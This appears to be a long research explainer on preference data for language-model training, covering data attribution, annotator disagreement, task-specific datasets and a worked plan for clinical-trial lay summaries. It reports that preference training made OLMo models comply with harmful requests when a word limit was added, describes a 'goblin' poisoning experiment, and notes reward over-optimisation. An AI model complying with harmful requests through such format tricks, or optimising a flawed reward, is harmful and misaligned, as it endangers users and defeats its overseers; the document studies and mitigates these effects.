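Some of these behaviours are too odd for anyone to have written a test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of prompts asking for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. The chosen answers told the story, and the rejected ones politely declined. The physics flattery would also have been easy to miss, because general tests of sycophancy showed little change.

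After DPO, the models complied with more harmful requests but also refused fewer harmless ones, so the data seems to have taught them to refuse less in general. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* separately found that Olmo 3 became less safe after DPO.

Bhalla and colleagues added mentions of goblins to 5% of the instruction examples and 5% of the preference pairs to test their fixes on a behaviour with a known cause. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated prompts.

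### Tracing a behaviour to single examples

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Xiao and Aranguri, examines a similar problem in the older OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction. For example, it would write a message spreading false information about a competitor if the user asked for no more than 50 words, but it refused without the word limit, as it had before DPO.

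Xiao and Aranguri collected prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They ran both answers to each prompt through the earlier version of the model and subtracted its average internal activity on the refusal from that on the harmful answer. Averaged over the prompts, this gave a direction that represents the behaviour. They did the same subtraction for all 378,000 training pairs, chosen minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. Then they changed the data and repeated the training:

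- Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63%.
- Swapping the labels on those pairs cut them by 78%, with a small loss in maths.
- Removing data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the answers cut them by 84%.

Once they had this direction, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing. Ranking it with a judge model cost $500 and led to a smaller reduction.

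The five highest-ranked pairs included a poem mocking a public figure's looks and explicit comic stories about fictional characters, and none was about weapons or fraud. In each pair, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. In another pair from the same dataset, the chosen answer refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that many of the top pairs are mislabeled, but many people would defend the mocking poem as satire. Removing 30,000 such pairs would probably also remove some of the fiction and role-play, which is already scarce in preference data.

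Bhalla and colleagues had more success correcting the reward. They scored how strongly each answer expressed the unwanted concept and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Removing pairs can only stop a model from learning a behaviour, whereas a large enough correction can train the model against it.

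All of these methods work less well when concepts overlap. Corrections aimed at bold text also reduced tables and emoji, and flattery about physics is hard to separate from flattery in general. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reaches the conclusion in its title by testing removal on 25,000 instruction examples.

Outsiders could do this work only because the individual chosen and rejected answers, the model from just before preference training, and the training recipe were public. Goodfire sells a product based on these methods and Ai2 has an interest in promoting open data, but other researchers can download the same pairs and repeat the experiments.

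### Whose judgments do the labels record?

The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF judged answers as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena's visitors judged answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Any of these differences could explain why the three datasets differ so much on agreement. But the annotators also judged different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of their background. Language doesn't seem to be the reason, since the gap in Community Alignment's English portion was only 0.7 points.

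Other evidence on annotators' backgrounds is limited and mixed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments, with ten people judging each scenario. It found that all demographic groups favoured actions showing a given trait at similar rates, though it recommends including more cultures in future. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) hypothesises that demographic information helps predict individual ratings, but it also describes an earlier model that gained nothing from it.

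Some biases are hard to study with public data. To find out whether certain annotators mark down answers signed with a woman's name, a researcher needs to know who judged each pair and which names appeared. *BA-DPO* reports no known public preference dataset with both, so it uses simulated annotators.

The effect of instructions is clearer, since InstructGPT's annotators were told to apply different priorities to the training data and the final evaluation. Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow such instructions or their own values.

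*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions shared by a group of annotators can bias them all in the same direction. For instance, if everyone is tired at the end of a long shift, they may all prefer whichever answer is easier to read. Agreement checks wouldn't catch this, because the annotators would agree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, but that can't rule out a shared bias.

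Disagreement between annotators can be just as hard to interpret. If two annotators disagree about the safe dose of a medicine, someone can look it up and correct the label, but if they disagree about whether blunt or gentle criticism of a poem is better, both labels may accurately record what each person wants. One practical test is whether the disagreement is predictable: an annotator who picks the gentler answer nine times out of ten probably has a stable taste, while one who changes their mind on seeing the same pair again may be guessing.

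Researchers can run this test only if they can link verdicts to individual annotators. Filtering for agreement, as HelpSteer3-Preference does, removes careless labels but also some real differences in taste.

Keeping every vote doesn't protect a minority either. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer blunt criticism and 40% prefer gentle criticism. A reward model trained on all their votes would give blunt answers a bonus of 0.41, the same as for long answers in the earlier example. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a language model that had been blunt half the time would become blunt 98% of the time. To give both groups what they want, the model needs information about the person asking, which in the Meta study made models more likely to agree when they shouldn't.

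## Does general preference data carry over to a specific task?

A developer who wants a better coding assistant could train it on preference pairs about code alone, or on a broad mixture that includes some code. Djuhera and colleagues compared the two approaches by applying DPO to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained on one dataset at a time with fixed settings and tested the resulting models on 14 benchmarks. Four of the five datasets were general. The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, has about 55,000 pairs in which the chosen answer is working code with explanatory comments and the rejected answer contains deliberate bugs.

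| Training data | Llama: HumanEval (code) | Llama: ARC-C (science reasoning) | Llama: average of 14 | Qwen: HumanEval | Qwen: ARC-C | Qwen: average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 57.9 | 55.0 | 50.1 | 72.7 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 67.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 | 80.5 | 60.3 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mix | 64.6 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 78.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.6 | 56.9 | 51.4 | 76.1 | 60.3 | 58.4 |
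| HelpSteer2 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 50.4 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 70.7 | 45.1 | 50.2 | 84.5 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix (selected from all five) | 69.1 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 82.3 | 62.4 | 62.1 |

The code pairs produced the best coding scores for both models. But they lowered Llama's score by almost ten points on ARC-C and by about seven on each of two common-sense tests, so its overall average hardly moved. Qwen lost 2.7 points on one common-sense test and nothing on ARC-C. Specialised data can damage other abilities, but how much depends on the model. Some side effects are also hard to predict. Llama's score on TruthfulQA, which does not test coding, rose by nine points.

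Training on the Tülu 3 data raised Llama's HumanEval score by 9.3 points, compared with 12.8 from code pairs, and Qwen's by 7.8, compared with 11.9. On HumanEval+, which runs more tests on the same problems, Llama gained only 3.1 points, compared with 7.3 from code pairs. About 34,000 of the Tülu 3 pairs are coding pairs, so these gains don't come purely from general data. HelpSteer2 is a better test because it has only about 550 coding pairs. It raised HumanEval by 1.2 points for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen, but it is also the smallest dataset, which may explain its small effect.

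### UltraMix and the cost of ignoring the task

To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues first filtered all five datasets without regard to task. They kept a pair if its prompt was well written and not very easy, and if the reward model FsfairX scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. They then dropped the quarter of pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen answers from each general set, kept only the top fifth of the code set, and removed duplicates, which left 170,000 pairs.

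This version had a slightly better average than the Tülu 3 data but did worse on code and on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following. Llama scored 65.6 instead of 67.2 on HumanEval and 79.4 instead of 80.4 on IFEval. Qwen also scored lower on both.

The filter had removed far more of some tasks than others. According to the paper's full breakdown, the Tülu 3 data has about 104,500 information-seeking pairs and the first UltraMix had 53,400. Reasoning pairs fell from about 24,800 to 9,500. Djuhera and colleagues argue that such pairs teach instruction-following, which other tasks also depend on. The number of coding pairs rose slightly in the same breakdown, so a shortage of code wouldn't explain the lower coding scores. (The paper's other breakdown, which conflicts with this one, has coding pairs falling by about 5,000.)

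The researchers added back 17,000 high-scoring pairs, particularly for maths and code, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs and gave a higher average score than the Tülu 3 data on all eight models they tested. On HumanEval, it came within 1.6 points of the code-only data for Llama and 2.3 for Qwen, without the losses that the code-only data caused elsewhere.

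These scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers revised the recipe after seeing how the first version did on the same benchmarks. Although UltraMix is a blend, 81% of it comes from the Tülu 3 data. Still, most developers would probably accept a slightly lower coding score to avoid Llama's ten-point loss in science reasoning.

### Are a quarter of the labels wrong?

FsfairX ranked the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs in the four general sets. Djuhera and colleagues describe the other pairs as misaligned, but a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. If labels are correct with probability $a$, the reward model is correct with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

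$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose the reward model and the labels agree on 75% of pairs. If the reward model is right 90% of the time, about 81% of the labels are right. If it is right 80% of the time, about 92% are right. If it is right only 75% of the time, all of the labels could be right.

The errors aren't fully independent either. FsfairX's training data included part of UltraFeedback, so it may have learned some of the mistakes it was supposed to catch. Djuhera and colleagues made the HelpSteer2 pairs themselves by averaging ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. This average can favour a longer, more complicated answer that the annotators found less helpful.

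Even benchmark labels are open to dispute. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a 2025 paper on a DeepSeek reward model, examines ten of the model's errors on each benchmark and finds a few where a human annotator disagreed with the official answer.

Removing the disputed pairs seems to help a little. On HelpSteer3, keeping only pairs whose labels matched the reward model's ranking raised the average benchmark score by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only pairs with a large reward gap lowered it by 1.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. The disputed pairs may have been mislabeled, or their responses may have been too similar in quality to teach the models much.

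### OpenAI's summarization study

The best-known early preference data for a single task comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. The posters had also written their own summaries, which the researchers could compare with the models' summaries.

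An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that annotators liked but researchers didn't. This time the researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing instructions. They hired annotators through a freelancing site and two labeling companies, paid them by the hour, trained them on shared examples, and kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Annotators could ask questions in a chat room and at office hours.

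For each comparison, an annotator wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The annotator then read the post and used a nine-point scale to mark which summary was better and how confident they were. The summaries came from the current model, earlier models and the Reddit users. Between rounds of labeling, the researchers retrained their models on all the data collected so far. They released 64,832 comparisons.

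On a subset of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one label. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team preferred to spend its budget on more comparisons. Leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement didn't improve the reward model.

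The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the method InstructGPT later used for general requests. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, it was about 70%, or 65% after a correction for its longer summaries.

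The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When an annotator had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76.4% of the time. When the researchers optimised a model too strongly for an early version of the reward, its summaries got worse, until people tended to prefer those with lower scores.

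The models also worked on news, although the researchers had trained them to summarise only Reddit posts. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the 6.7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long. The reward model's training evidently carried over too, since it agreed with annotators on 66.5% of news comparisons, about as often as annotators agreed with each other (66.9%).

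The study doesn't show that the task needed its own preference data, because it had no general preference set for comparison. The comparisons took thousands of hours of annotators' time, and the researchers couldn't afford to also collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries for a model to imitate. Some of the advantage might therefore have come from careful human work of any kind.

### How well do general reward models judge specialised work?

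Since 2025, researchers have tested reward models and judge models on specialised work. *Beyond Correctness* (ByteDance, 2025) uses 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,331 pairs of answers about Chinese law. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests judge models on long documents, including clinical reviews and scientific surveys.

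| Work judged | Judge | Agreement with the reference judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | Four score-only reward models, average | 52.7% |
| Creative writing | 14 general language models, average | 53.9% |
| Creative writing, English only | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that reasons in writing first | 81.8% |
| Chinese law | Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9% |
| Chinese law | Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 8B | 78.1% |
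| Chinese law | Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% |
| Clinical reviews, insight | GPT-5.2 | 41.1% |
| Clinical reviews, insight | Qwen3-32B | 56.7% |
| Scientific surveys, content | GPT-5.2 | 32.9% |
| Scientific surveys, content | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% |

Accuracy falls most in creative writing, where *Beyond Correctness* reports 52.7%, close to chance, compared with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench. Its test excludes texts with grammatical or factual errors and avoids large differences in length, so the models had to compare originality, style and emotional effect. On the English role-playing texts, none of the four score-only models scored above 51.7%.

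Only one of the three reward models that reason before judging reached 81.8%, the result the paper presents for the whole group, and it did so only in English. The three averaged about 65% over both languages. Two of the score-only models have identical English results in all eight genres, which is probably a copying error.

The drop is smaller in law, where the Llama-based Skywork model scored about 15 points below its average on general benchmarks. Language may explain part of the drop, since Skywork's training pairs are mostly English and the version built on Qwen, a Chinese model, scored seven points higher than the Llama-based one.

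The results for long documents depend heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-5.2 was far worse than DeepSeek-V4-Flash at judging scientific surveys, although it isn't a weak model in general. Some of its low scores may come from declaring ties, since a tie counts as an error when the experts had a preference. For clinical reviews, giving GPT-5.2 a rubric lowered its score to 38.9%.

### Does the subject matter more than the skill?

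Keeping to the supplied sources is a skill that lawyers share with doctors and journalists. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The better answer was the one that the passages supported, or a refusal if they didn't contain the answer.

| Training pairs for Ministral 8B | Accuracy on Victorian criminal law |
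|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General pairs about using sources | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| Both | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs, lengths balanced | 81.8% |
| Both, with the legal lengths balanced | 84.9% |

At first, general pairs seemed to help more than legal ones, but the test had only 156 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. In the legal pairs, refusals were usually much shorter than full answers, which interfered with the comparison. When the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected answers to reduce this difference in length, the legal pairs became far more useful. The first test alone would have wrongly suggested that legal data wasn't worth having.

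The trained model also improved on American law, by 16.2 points on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes and 4.3 on bar exam questions. Before training, it had answered "yes" to almost every housing question, so part of the 16.2-point gain came from answering "yes" less often. The 4.3-point gain is within the margin of error. As with summaries of Reddit posts and news, the skill seems to carry over better than knowledge of the subject. But language models labeled all the legal pairs, and no lawyer checked them.

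*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports a similar effect without preference pairs. After training with a reward improved for medical tasks, a 27-billion-parameter model also gained 7.4 points in finance, 5.6 in law and 13.2 in chemistry. Training for one specialised field can evidently help in others when the tasks call for similar habits.

### Do stronger general models make special data unnecessary?

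Huang and colleagues make the best case that general preference data carries over to a specific task. General language models took the top places in their legal test, and LegalOne-8B, a model trained for law, scored 74.7%, slightly below the general Qwen3-8B at 75.7%. The researchers also trained judges on 39,000 legal preference pairs. Training Qwen3-8B to write out its judgments raised its accuracy to 79.0%, but training it to give only a score lowered its accuracy to 73.0%. Showing Qwen3-8B a reference answer, without the legal training, raised its accuracy to 82.3%. They recommend using a strong general model with reference answers instead of training a legal reward model.

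Two features of the study made that conclusion more likely. First, for test questions without an automatic check, a proprietary language model scored the answers, and the researchers kept only pairs on which a person agreed with the result, which removed cases where such models misjudge the law. Second, GPT-5.2 labelled the training pairs, 33,000 of which came from exam questions. The experiment shows that machine-labelled exam data adds little to a capable judge model, but comparisons by practising lawyers might add more.

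Even with a good judge, some other kinds of task data are still necessary. The reference answers that helped so much came from legal sources, and somebody had to collect them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that medicine, finance and science need rewards with expert knowledge built in, because a correct final answer can come from dangerous reasoning.

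General models also aren't the best at every task. *RSIMed* (November 2026) reports that a medical model trained on a task using hospital records beat GPT-5.6 on that task. The model was trained by reinforcement learning with reference answers, so this is evidence for task-specific training rather than for preference pairs. In creative writing, Chen and colleagues tested newer judges on 526 of the ByteDance pairs, and GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators only 52.7% of the time. Models released since then may do better, but a developer would need to test them on the task to know.

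Collecting comparisons from specialists doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The model clinicians preferred most failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, the second least preferred of the 12 models listed. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so these figures can't be used to rank them by safety.

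When clinicians compared answers, length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of their choices than harmlessness and accuracy did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features, though an incomplete answer can be dangerous in medicine. They reversed a clinician's preference whenever the clinician had scored the chosen answer lower for harmlessness or accuracy, so that the ranking would reflect safety. They could do this only because the clinicians had scored those qualities separately.

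## What would a preference dataset for one task require?

A developer building a preference dataset for one task has to make most of the design decisions before anyone compares two answers. Summarising clinical trial reports in plain language for patients is a good example. The reports are often public, so source material is plentiful, but a patient and a physician may disagree about which summary is better.

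### Define the task and its readers

European law already partly defines a lay summary of a clinical trial. Article 37 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires a trial's sponsor to submit one, according to *Good Lay Summary Practice*, an article about the official guidance. An annex to the regulation lists ten items it must contain. *Summaries of clinical trial results for laypersons* (2017), from ECRIN, a European clinical research network, gives the aim as accurate, balanced and understandable information that includes benefits and risks.

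Patients have their own priorities for what a lay summary should include. In *Developing lay summaries and thank you notes in paediatric pragmatic clinical trials*, nearly all participants wanted to know a study's purpose, methods, length and results. Some also asked about side effects and how many people had taken part. These priorities don't determine whether accuracy or readability should come first when accuracy makes a summary harder to read.

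The definition also needs to specify the intended reader. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested medical summaries on 50 Americans without medical training. About 83% were familiar with depression, but only 6% with nephritis, an inflammation of the kidneys. A summary that suits someone who has lived with kidney disease for ten years may confuse someone diagnosed last week.

A workable definition of the task might be to summarize the report of one trial in at most 80 words for an adult who has the condition but no medical training. The summary would cover what the trial tested, what happened and what harm it found. It would not advise the reader on whether to take the drug.

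### Collect real requests

General datasets contain little material for this task. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, even if it appeared in fiction. They also limited the conversation before each answer to 2,000 words, which is enough for a trial's abstract but not for most full reports.

Chan and colleagues chose 119 of Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence, covering 12 topics including cancer, diabetes and depression. Each review had a plain-language summary by its author or editor. Someone building a dataset from single trials could also sample reports by condition, but should sample by result as well. A dataset of mostly successful trials would give the model little practice at explaining that a drug didn't work.

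Developers are also poor at guessing what people will ask. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and choose between two answers. About a third of the questions asked for an explanation of a concept, and fewer than 5% asked the model to find papers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site for licensed clinicians, where only a third of the questions resembled the factual-recall questions in medical benchmarks. Before finalizing the prompts, the builder should give some patients trial reports to read and record the questions they ask.

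Somebody then has to check the prompts. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, people in each occupation wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average. Trial summaries need less checking, but a reviewer should still confirm that each report contains the figures a good summary needs.

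### Produce answers that differ in ways that matter

The two answers should differ in the qualities the builder wants to teach and as little as possible in anything else. Zhao and colleagues gave both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers, told them to avoid bold text and bullet points, and had another model remove any remaining formatting. Both summaries of a trial should likewise come from the same report and have similar lengths.

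The dataset should include many pairs that target two kinds of error. One is adding false information while simplifying. *FactPICO* (2024) compared plain-language summaries of trials and found a clear trade-off between simplicity and factuality. GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote simpler summaries than Alpaca, but theirs were less factual. Those models are long out of date, but simplifying a report still means adding explanations that aren't in it, and any of them could be wrong.

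The other is repeating spin, wording that makes a trial's results look better than they were. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) showed models pairs of abstracts with and without spin, and the models were generally more swayed by it than human experts had been in an earlier study. A model misled by spin may repeat the mistake to patients in simpler words.

Subtle and obvious errors are both useful. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) balances pairs whose answers' scores differ by one point out of five with pairs whose scores differ by two or more. If pilot judges call most pairs a tie, the builder needs harder reports or a wider range of models. Wang and colleagues found that verdicts in their multilingual data clustered around a tie, possibly because the prompts came from early ChatGPT users and were too easy to reveal differences between the models.

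### Two summaries of one trial

In a hypothetical trial, 600 people with knee arthritis took either a new drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Pain fell by 2.1 points on a ten-point scale with the drug and 1.8 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. Nausea affected 18% of people on the drug and 6% on the placebo. The abstract calls the drug "promising, particularly in older patients", because people over 65 did somewhat better on it.

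The prompt contains the report and the request "Summarise this trial in under 80 words for someone with knee arthritis and no medical training." Two models each write a response.

> Answer A: Good news for people with sore knees. After 12 weeks on a new tablet, people had less pain than before, and older people seemed to benefit most. A few people felt sick.

> Answer B: The trial did not meet its primary endpoint. Mean pain scores fell by 2.1 points with the drug and 1.8 with placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nausea occurred in 18% of patients on the drug and 6% of those on placebo.

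A layperson may well prefer A, which is friendly and easy to follow. It is also hard to catch out, since people on the tablet did have less pain than before. But so did people on the placebo, and a physician would reject A because it suggests that the drug works. The annotators' instructions need a rule for this:

> If only one summary would give a reader a wrong idea of whether the treatment worked or how often it caused harm, choose the other, even if it is harder to read. If they are equally accurate, choose the one that a reader without medical training would understand better.

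B wins under this rule. The pair still has a flaw, because B also contains far more jargon than A, and training would reward the jargon along with the accuracy. The remedy is a third answer:

> Answer C: The new tablet didn't clearly work better than a dummy pill. Pain eased by about two points out of ten in both groups. About 18 in 100 people felt sick on the tablet, compared with 6 in 100 on the dummy pill.

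Answer C is more accurate than A and more readable than B. Training on both pairs teaches the model to keep the facts and avoid the jargon, so a writer who can produce answers like C may be more useful to the project than another judge.

### Find people who can judge

A single verdict from one kind of judge would miss much of this. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated summaries on four qualities and also ranked them overall. Human-written summaries scored higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but lower than GPT's and Claude's for coherence. The paper suggests this helps explain why studies that collect only an overall preference often find models competitive with human writers.

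Readers can't reliably report their own understanding either. According to Chan and colleagues, Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025) found in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* that people rated human-written and model-written medical summaries about equally but understood the human-written ones better.

It therefore makes sense for a physician to check each summary against the report for errors and misleading claims, and for laypeople to say which summary they find clearer. The builder stores these judgments separately and applies the rule to get the final label. Research on simplified radiology reports also uses both groups. The 38 studies in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* used 387 laypeople and 121 clinicians in total.

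Experts' credentials are easier to check than their judgment. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. The 102 researchers in SciArena's first phase each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and took an hour of training. GDPval's experts needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Wu and colleagues verified American clinicians through their National Provider Identifier, a number assigned to US healthcare providers, or through an account on the professional network Doximity.

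Laypeople need screening too, because someone with medical training can no longer tell which words are hard. Chan and colleagues excluded anyone who had a medical background, had taken advanced biology courses or had shadowed clinicians. They initially recruited 397 people, of whom 128 were eligible and completed the opening survey, and 50 finished all the stages.

It is an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Search Arena* that only the person who asked knows what they wanted. Lambert, however, mentions John Schulman's concern that people may reward answers that agree with them. With trial summaries, for example, a patient with bad knees might choose Answer A because it is good news. Patients with the condition are probably best placed to judge clarity, but someone with less at stake should check the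 claims.

### Pilot the instructions

Even experts read instructions differently at first. Chan and colleagues asked three medical annotators to pick the terms and comprehension questions that mattered most for each review. On ten shared reviews, their choices overlapped by 53% for terms and 41% for questions, measured as items chosen in common divided by all items chosen. The annotators discussed their differences and then divided the remaining 109 reviews among themselves.

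The equivalent here would be to have ten judges label the same 50 pairs and discuss their disagreements together. They would need to settle questions such as whether leaving out a rare side effect gives a reader "a wrong idea" of the harm, and whether "about one in five" counts as an error for 18%. Their answers should be added to the written instructions before the main work starts.

The vendor can also affect how annotators use the scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators often rated one answer "better" or "much better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, though Translated's annotators also had different prompts. A builder who uses two vendors should give both some of the same pairs.

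How the summaries are displayed can also affect judgments. Lambert warns that the opening of an answer can influence the verdict too much, and that users may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Judges should see both complete summaries at the same time, in random order. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average verdict was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so neither position had a noticeable advantage overall.

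### What would it cost?

A dataset of 3,000 pairs with three judgments each requires 9,000 judgments. If each judgment takes 10 minutes, the work takes 1,500 hours and costs $90,000 at $60 an hour, excluding recruitment and checking. The total depends heavily on these assumptions.

| Plan for 3,000 pairs | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges at $60 an hour, 10 minutes each | 1,500 | $90,000 |
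| One physician at $150 an hour and two laypeople at $20, 10 minutes each | 1,500 | $95,000 |
| Three specialists at $60 an hour, 72 minutes each | 10,800 | $648,000 |

Splitting the work between physicians and laypeople costs little more than paying everyone the same rate, and it lets each group judge what it knows. The hourly rates are assumptions, and Chan and colleagues paid their lay participants only $8 an hour.

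The 72-minute figure is based on *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), in which specialists spent more than 120 hours on 200 summaries, or at least 36 minutes on each. They scored several qualities, explained their scores and marked individual concepts. A simple comparison doesn't require any of this, but a physician who has to read a full trial report before judging two summaries could easily need more than 10 minutes. Timing the pilot is the cheapest way to find out how long a comparison takes. If the ten judges suggested above each compared all 50 pairs at 10 minutes a pair, the pilot would take about 83 hours and cost $5,000 at $60 an hour.

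### Measure agreement before removing anything

Agreement shows whether the instructions work, but the raw percentage needs a correction for luck. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two SciArena experts chose the same verdict 82% of the time. They could pick either answer, a tie or "both bad". If they had voted at random in the same proportions as the site's users, they would have agreed about 40% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.82 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.70. Zhao and colleagues report 0.76 because they use a weighted kappa, which treats a partial disagreement, such as a tie against a win, as less serious than a reversal.

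| Dataset | Size | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 paid annotators in 77 countries and regions | Weighted kappa of 0.89, after filtering |
| SciArena | 20,832 votes | Researchers | 82% between experts, weighted kappa of 0.76 |
| Search Arena | 12,652 votes | Members of the public judging answers to their own questions | 68% between experts and users, without ties |
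| GDPval | 220 published tasks | Professionals in each occupation | 71% between experts |

We can't rank the datasets by these figures, because Wang and colleagues measured agreement only after their filter had picked the three closest verdicts on each pair. Such a filter can create agreement by itself. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three will always match. The six-point scale makes the effect smaller, and some pairs had only three annotators, but the 0.89 still describes agreement in the cleaned data rather than how often two annotators would agree. The builder of a new dataset should report agreement both before and after filtering.

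SciArena's experts also rejudged some pairs at least two weeks later and gave the same verdict 94% of the time. They agreed with themselves more often than with one another, so some of their disagreements probably reflect stable differences in opinion. For trial summaries, the builder should also compare the physicians' verdicts with the laypeople's. If members of each group agree with one another but the two groups often reach opposite verdicts, the builder needs to revise the rule, because adding judges won't resolve the disagreement.

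High agreement still doesn't show that judges reward the right things. Search Arena and SciArena both collect votes on answers with citations, and both added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model to see which ones were associated with winning. A positive coefficient means voters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
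| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Citations that are irrelevant | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

Search Arena's users favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while the researchers who voted on SciArena tended to reject answers with irrelevant citations. The researchers' expertise may explain the difference, but the two sites also had different questions and models, and SciArena made the formatting uniform. Both analyses relied on language models to check the citations. Even so, anyone building a dataset for a task that depends on sources has good reason to pay for judges who will open the cited sources.

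### Hold out a test set

Before training, the builder sets aside some trials for testing. All the summaries of one trial must go in the same set, either training or test, or the model could learn the trial's result in training and repeat it in the test. The builder can use the held-out pairs to test a reward model. To test the language model itself, judges need to compare new answers it generates for the held-out prompts before and after training.

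Suppose judges prefer the trained model's summary in 55% of 400 such comparisons. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{400}} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 60%. A model whose summaries really win 55% of the time would come out clearly ahead in only about half of such tests. For a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement, the builder needs about 780 comparisons.

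Comparisons from the same trial aren't fully independent. If the 400 comparisons come from 100 trials, with four from each, and results within a trial have a correlation of 0.2, the test is only as precise as one with 400/1.6 = 250 independent comparisons, and the margin of error grows to about 6 points. Using 400 different trials avoids the problem. If each comparison gets three 10-minute judgments, the test costs about $12,000 at $60 an hour. The builder must pay most of that again for every new model, because its answers will need new judgments.

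### Check that the work itself improves

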